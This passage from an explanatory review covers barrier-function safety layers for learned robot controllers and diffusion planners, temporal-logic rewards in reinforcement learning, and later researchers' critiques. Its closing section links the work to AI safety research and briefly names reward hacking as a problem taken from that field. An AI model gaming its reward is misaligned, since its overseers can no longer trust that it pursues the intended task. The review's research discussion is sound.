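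In the main test, simulated cars from two roads merged into one lane, and each had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Xiao and colleagues trained ten models with BarrierNet and compared them with ordinary networks. When the expert kept some spare distance, all ten BarrierNet models stayed within the limit, while ordinary networks sometimes broke it. When the expert drove exactly at the limit, the BarrierNet cars could dip slightly below it, because the layer holds each command for a short interval but checks the condition only at the start. BarrierNet needed less than 0.01 seconds of computing time, compared with 30 seconds for the optimal controller it imitated.

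A second test used 100 demonstrations of a wheeled robot driving around a circular obstacle. BarrierNet avoided the obstacle and stayed closer to the expert's path than a network with a fixed filter, while an ordinary network collided. The test's design favoured BarrierNet in both comparisons. The expert was itself a barrier controller, so BarrierNet could learn penalties that reproduced the expert's behaviour. The ordinary network's inputs didn't include the obstacle, so it couldn't react when the experimenters made the obstacle larger.

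According to the paper's theorem, BarrierNet is safe if the penalties don't change abruptly. But the proof assumes that some command satisfies the condition, so it doesn't cover states where none does. The network now sets the constants, and it could set them to the values for which the car with weak brakes had no such command.

The code for the navigation experiments also departs from the theorem. If k₁ changes over time, dψ/dt includes the term b × dk₁/dt, which the code sets to zero. In the car-following example, with 10 metres to spare and k₁ falling by 0.1 per second, omitting this term would raise the acceleration limit by 1 m/s².

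### Barriers for generated paths

Xiao and his MIT colleagues next applied barriers to networks that don't issue commands directly. In 2023 they added barriers to neural ordinary differential equations, networks that compute an output by following a learned differential equation. They then turned to diffusion planners, which generate a whole path at once. Given a starting point and a destination, such a planner begins with a path of random points. A trained network moves the points slightly at each of many steps until they resemble the paths in its training data, but nothing stops a point from ending up inside an obstacle.

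*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the barrier condition to these steps. It treats the path as the system and the movement of its points as the input. Because the planner can move each point directly, the input always appears in the first derivative, and the calculation needs neither a robot model nor a high-order barrier. After each step, SafeDiffuser makes the smallest change to the network's update that satisfies the condition at every point. All points on the final path should lie in the safe set.

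The 2023 experiments compared SafeDiffuser with the same planner without barriers. The table shows the results for the harder of two constraints in each task. A value of zero or more means the path is safe.

| Task | Constraint value, without → with barriers | Task score, without → with | Seconds per step, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | −0.894 → about −0.0000005 | 1.016 → 0.762 to 0.806 | 0.007 → about 0.107 |
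| Two-legged walker | −4.891 → about −0.00000007 | 0.346 → 0.312 | 0.037 → 0.183 |
| One-legged hopper | −1.862 → about −0.00000006 | 0.455 → 0.430 | 0.038 → 0.170 |
| Robot arm | −0.065 → 0.069 | 0.650 → 0.925 | 0.038 → 0.088 |

The negative values are about the size of rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, so the barriers did remove the violations. The average score fell most in the maze, by 21% to 25%, but scores varied so much between runs that the true loss is uncertain. At 256 steps, planning a path in the maze would take about 27 seconds instead of 2. The robot arm's score rose, perhaps because staying within the joint limits prevented collisions.

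The 2023 proof has a gap. A random path usually starts outside the safe set, and the condition only guarantees that the violation shrinks exponentially. A point that starts 1 unit outside could still be e^(−εN) units outside after N steps, where ε is the constant in the barrier condition. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, fixes this by aiming for a point slightly inside the safe set. If that margin is large enough, the point crosses the boundary within N steps.

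A path can also satisfy the constraint at every point and still be useless, because some points may get stuck against an obstacle while their neighbours move on, leaving a jump that the robot can't follow. Two variants of SafeDiffuser reduce this problem by enforcing the constraint loosely at first and tightening it as the path takes shape. The guarantee still covers only the points on the path, so Xiao and colleagues suggest a separate barrier-based controller to keep the robot safe between them.

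In *ABNet*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe earlier safe-learning methods as hard to train and prone to unstable commands when the inputs are noisy. To address this, their network uses several "heads", each of which can learn a safe policy from a different part of the observation, and replaces the optimisation in the final layer with an explicit formula. They report better robustness than existing models in obstacle avoidance, robot manipulation and driving from camera images, and they still prove that the combined network is safe.

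### Models, sensors and safe sets

The proofs for robot control assume that the designer knows how the system moves. The car-following example assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the correct limit on u falls by 3 m/s², and a filter that uses the old limit may brake too late.

They also assume accurate sensing. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, a sensor that overestimates the gap by 2 metres raises the limit on acceleration by 2 m/s². BarrierNet can take obstacle positions from a separate tracking network, but its theorem doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

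Finally, someone has to define the safe set correctly. SafeDiffuser needs a smooth mathematical function for every constraint, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these functions may be unknown. They propose learning them from recorded paths, which would make the safe set only as reliable as the recordings. Even a precisely defined set can leave out a hazard. The barriers in the hot dog experiment tracked the gripper's position, so the arm's elbow could have hit the grill while every barrier value stayed positive.

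## How other researchers have used and tested these methods

Researchers outside Belta's group have mostly built on its methods by replacing the parts that limited them. Some control theorists start with Xiao and Belta's high-order barrier functions and try to remove the need for a model of the robot. In reinforcement learning, researchers often use the robustness reward as a baseline for newer methods. An experiment with human readers has also cast doubt on the idea that temporal-logic formulas are easy to understand.

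### Citations and a recent survey

Other researchers cite Belta often, but citation databases don't show how much they use these two methods. Rankless' *Călin Belta*, a page based on the OpenAlex database, listed 208 papers and about 4,800 citations in August 2025. Scinapse's *Calin Belta* lists 362 publications and 7,328 citations. The gap may be partly because Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited.

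Both figures cover Belta's whole career, including work on path planning and verification, without separating out the papers on temporal-logic rewards or high-order barriers. They also leave out the 2021 BarrierNet paper, which he didn't co-write. Even separate citation counts for each paper would treat self-citations and passing mentions the same as papers that build on the method, so how later papers use the method is better evidence.

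Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues survey the wider field in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). They separate methods that use a specification to guide learning from methods that check whether a finished policy meets it. Temporal-logic rewards belong to the first group because they shape the policy without providing any proof about it. The researchers treat barrier functions as one kind of safety certificate and also cover the main alternative, which is to calculate which states a system could reach. They cite a 2019 review by Belta and Sadra Sadraddini on building controllers by optimisation, but note that it doesn't address learned controllers.

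### Barrier functions without a model

High-order barrier functions require a model of how the robot moves. In *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems*, Lanza, Köhler and colleagues (2026) start from Xiao and Belta's definition and look for a version that doesn't need one.

Lanza and colleagues first show that the definition fails on a simple task, keeping a cart within 1 metre of the centre of a track by controlling its acceleration. Ong and colleagues had already found this for b = 1 − x², and Lanza and colleagues prove that no other single function works either. To meet the definition, the function can depend only on the cart's position. It must be zero at both ends of the track and positive in between, so it has a peak. The slope there is zero, so acceleration drops out of the condition.

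A designer who knows the model can avoid this problem by using a separate barrier for each end, 1 − x and 1 + x. With k₁ = k₂ = 1 and speed v, the two conditions require an acceleration between −2v − (1 + x) and −2v + (1 − x). That range is always 2 m/s² wide, so a suitable command exists whenever the motor is strong enough. The example therefore shows a limit of single barrier functions more than of Xiao and Belta's method as a whole.

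To remove the model, Lanza and colleagues borrow from funnel control, which keeps a tracking error within set limits by pushing back harder as the error approaches them. For a robot arm, let e be the difference between the actual and planned joint angles, divided by the largest difference allowed. Let w be the difference between the actual and planned velocities, divided by a scale that the designer chooses. They define

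β = w + e/(1 − |e|²)

and use b = ½(1 − |β|²) as the barrier. The second term of β grows without limit as |e| approaches 1, so keeping |β| below 1 forces the arm back towards its plan before the error reaches the limit. Because β includes the velocity, the motors' torque affects b directly, and an ordinary first-order barrier condition is enough.

The controller measures joint angles and velocities but doesn't need the arm's masses or equations of motion. It relies on some general facts, such as that a push accelerates the arm roughly in the direction of the push. In a simulation of a seven-joint arm, it kept the combined error in the joint angles below 0.01 throughout a movement and followed a separate torque signal whenever the arm was far enough from the limit.

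The method is cautious. If the limits are constant, an error that starts below about 62% of its allowed size stays below that level, because above it |β| can be less than 1 only if the error is shrinking. The designer also can't tell in advance how much torque the arm will need. The proof guarantees that the torque has a finite maximum, but that maximum depends on the unknown dynamics. Weak motors therefore remain a problem, as weak brakes were for the car.

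*Verification and Synthesis Methods for High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) deals directly with limited inputs. It uses sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, to check existing barrier functions and construct new ones that guarantee continued safety. The paper describes computational methods for doing this as still lacking, six years after Xiao and Belta's first paper. Xu (2025), in *High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, proposes a formulation based on a truncated Taylor series, which approximates future values of the barrier from its current derivatives. In simulated collision-avoidance tests, this formulation maintained safety with a simpler design. Both papers support the view that adopting the definition is easier than choosing the functions.

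### Robustness rewards and their rivals

Several teams have followed Aksaray and colleagues in adding past states to a learning robot's current state. Bozkurt and colleagues list three in their 2026 paper on reward machines: Ikemoto and Ushio; Wang and colleagues; and Muniraj, Vamvoudakis and Farhood, who used stored histories for several robots facing opponents. Other teams replaced the history with a few extra variables, much as Venkataraman's team did with flags.

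Bozkurt and colleagues call stored histories intractable for long tasks, and their experiments support this. But they didn't run the 2016 algorithm. Their comparison methods used a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and received the robustness score, rather than its exponential, at each step.

In another test, they built a second version of the reward machine that gave no partial credit for inequalities, treating each as simply true or false. It satisfied the formulas about as often as the graded version, though usually by a smaller margin. The tasks differ too much from the 2016 patrol for a direct comparison, but a graded score evidently isn't always necessary for learning.

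Another approach does not use robustness. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues wanted robots to learn tasks that never end. They describe the STL and TLTL rewards as suitable for tasks with time limits or finite trajectories. All four authors were at Duke University, and Bozkurt later published with Belta.

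They translate the formula into an automaton with certain accepting states. A run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Each visit earns a reward of 1 − γ_B, where γ_B is slightly below 1, and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Steps between visits multiply later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1. Ignoring that small reduction, a run that keeps visiting earns

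(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

With γ_B = 0.99, a run that stops after two visits earns only about 0.02. As both factors approach 1, the average total reward approaches the probability of satisfying the formula, which average robustness doesn't measure.

In one test, a simulated robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a dangerous area, and alert an adult if the baby woke. Combining the robot's position with the automaton gave 940 states. The robot learned to take different routes depending on whether the baby was awake.

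Researchers have corrected this line of work several times. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) report that other researchers found errors in two earlier automaton-based rewards, including one that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014. They also identify a problem in later papers that set γ to 1: the equation that a learning algorithm solves no longer determines the value of a dead end. The algorithm could give the dead end a value of 2, although no policy can earn more than 1, and choose it over the goal. Requiring dead ends to have a value of zero solves the problem.

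The 2016 STL theorem doesn't seem to have received the same scrutiny, perhaps because later researchers used the paper's idea of storing past states more than they relied on its guarantee.

### A test of TLTL

Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani compared TLTL with their own system, SPECTRL, in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). SPECTRL translates a task description into a reward and a monitor that records how much of the task the robot has completed. In their main tests, a simulated robot with limited fuel moved around a two-dimensional plane. It had to avoid an obstacle and reach one or more places, sometimes in a set order.

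Policies trained with the TLTL reward did about as well as SPECTRL's on some of the simpler tasks, though SPECTRL often learned faster. The TLTL policies did poorly on tasks that required memory. For example, a robot might have to visit a distant point and then return to its starting place before going somewhere else. When it is at the starting place, the right action depends on whether it has already made the trip. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani explain that the TLTL policy couldn't distinguish the two cases because it used a single neural network that received only the current state. SPECTRL's policy could distinguish them because it also received the state of the monitor.

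The comparison therefore shows a weakness in combining a TLTL reward with a policy that has no memory. It doesn't show how the reward would perform if the policy also received the current stage of the task as input. The hot dog system, published the same year by Li, Serlin and colleagues, used an automaton to track the stage.

### Tasks without a deadline

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022), Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin study when a learning algorithm can guarantee that, after a bounded amount of experience, it will very probably have found a policy close to the best one. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this in every environment unless some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach the door within ten steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the door"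 doesn't.

Suppose a robot must eventually open a door by pressing one of two buttons. Each press of the first button has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening the door, and the second button never works. If the robot keeps pressing the first button for ever, the door is certain to open. But a robot that practises with a million presses has at most a 0.1% chance of seeing the door open, so it will almost certainly have to guess which button is better. Practising for longer doesn't solve the general problem, because the chance per press could be even smaller.

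If the robot has only ten presses, even the better button has about a one in 100 million chance of opening the door. Choosing the wrong button therefore barely lowers the robot's chance of success, so its policy is still close to the best possible.

For this reason, the impossibility result doesn't apply to STL formulas with finite time intervals or to TLTL formulas on trajectories of a fixed maximum length. The guarantee then covers only that interval or length, so a policy that avoids an obstacle for 500 steps might hit it on the next one. The impossibility result doesn't contradict the convergence proof by Bozkurt and colleagues, which puts no limit on how long learning may take.

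### Can people read the formulas?

Belta's group has argued that people can read a formula and see what it rewards. Manganaris and colleagues also expect formal methods to make learned policies more interpretable. Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann tested this kind of claim in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). Leahy is a former student of Belta, so the test wasn't entirely independent.

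They recruited 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. Participants judged whether a set of STL constraints would keep a player in a grid-based game of capture the flag out of harm and still allow it to complete its task. On average, they answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Participants were more accurate when the constraints were valid than when they were faulty, because they tended to approve what they saw. In a safety review, approving faulty constraints is more dangerous than rejecting valid ones. Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

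The study is good evidence that a formula can have a precise meaning and still be hard for people to interpret. This is also a problem for formula inference, where an engineer is supposed to check a rule that an algorithm has extracted from data. But the study covered only one game and didn't ask participants to judge a hand-written reward or a neural network, so formulas might still be easier to check than either. A computer can also test a formula against recorded trajectories, so a reviewer could see examples of what the formula permits before approving it.

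### Which ideas began in Belta's group

Other researchers combined temporal logic with reinforcement learning before Belta's group did. Sadigh and colleagues published their automaton-based reward in 2014, a year before Jones and colleagues' first paper on robustness. Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu also published a learning method for temporal logic in 2014. Their algorithm estimated the probabilities of different moves but, as Xuan and colleagues point out, needed the possible moves to be specified in advance. Belta's group contributed the use of robustness as the reward, and later TLTL.

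The idea of tracking a task with an automaton is more widely shared. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, while Belta's group was developing its own automaton-based methods. Bozkurt's work connects the two lines of work, since his STL reward machines smooth inequalities as in the paper he wrote with Belta and Lin.

Lanza and colleagues trace control barrier functions to a 2007 paper by Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer, and cite Aaron Ames and others for the later theory. Xiao and Belta generalised the exponential version in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*. Lanza and colleagues credit the step-by-step construction both to them and to a 2018 paper by Xiangru Xu. Tan and colleagues, in Stockholm, developed another general version with different assumptions. Xiao and Belta's clearest contribution is therefore a general definition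 that other researchers now use, extend and criticise.

BarrierNet is less directly connected to the group. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) all listed MIT addresses on the paper, but two of the four, Wei Xiao and Xiao Li, had been Belta's doctoral students.

### Links to AI safety

Some AI safety researchers use similar tools. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes AI systems with a model of the world, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. *CBF-LLM* (2024), by Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue, uses a barrier-based filter to change a language model's choice of words and keep the text within a desired set.

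These similarities don't show that either project drew on Belta's group, because formal specifications and control barrier functions existed before the group applied them to learning. The evidence of influence in the other direction is clearer, since Li and colleagues took the problem of reward hacking from AI safety research.
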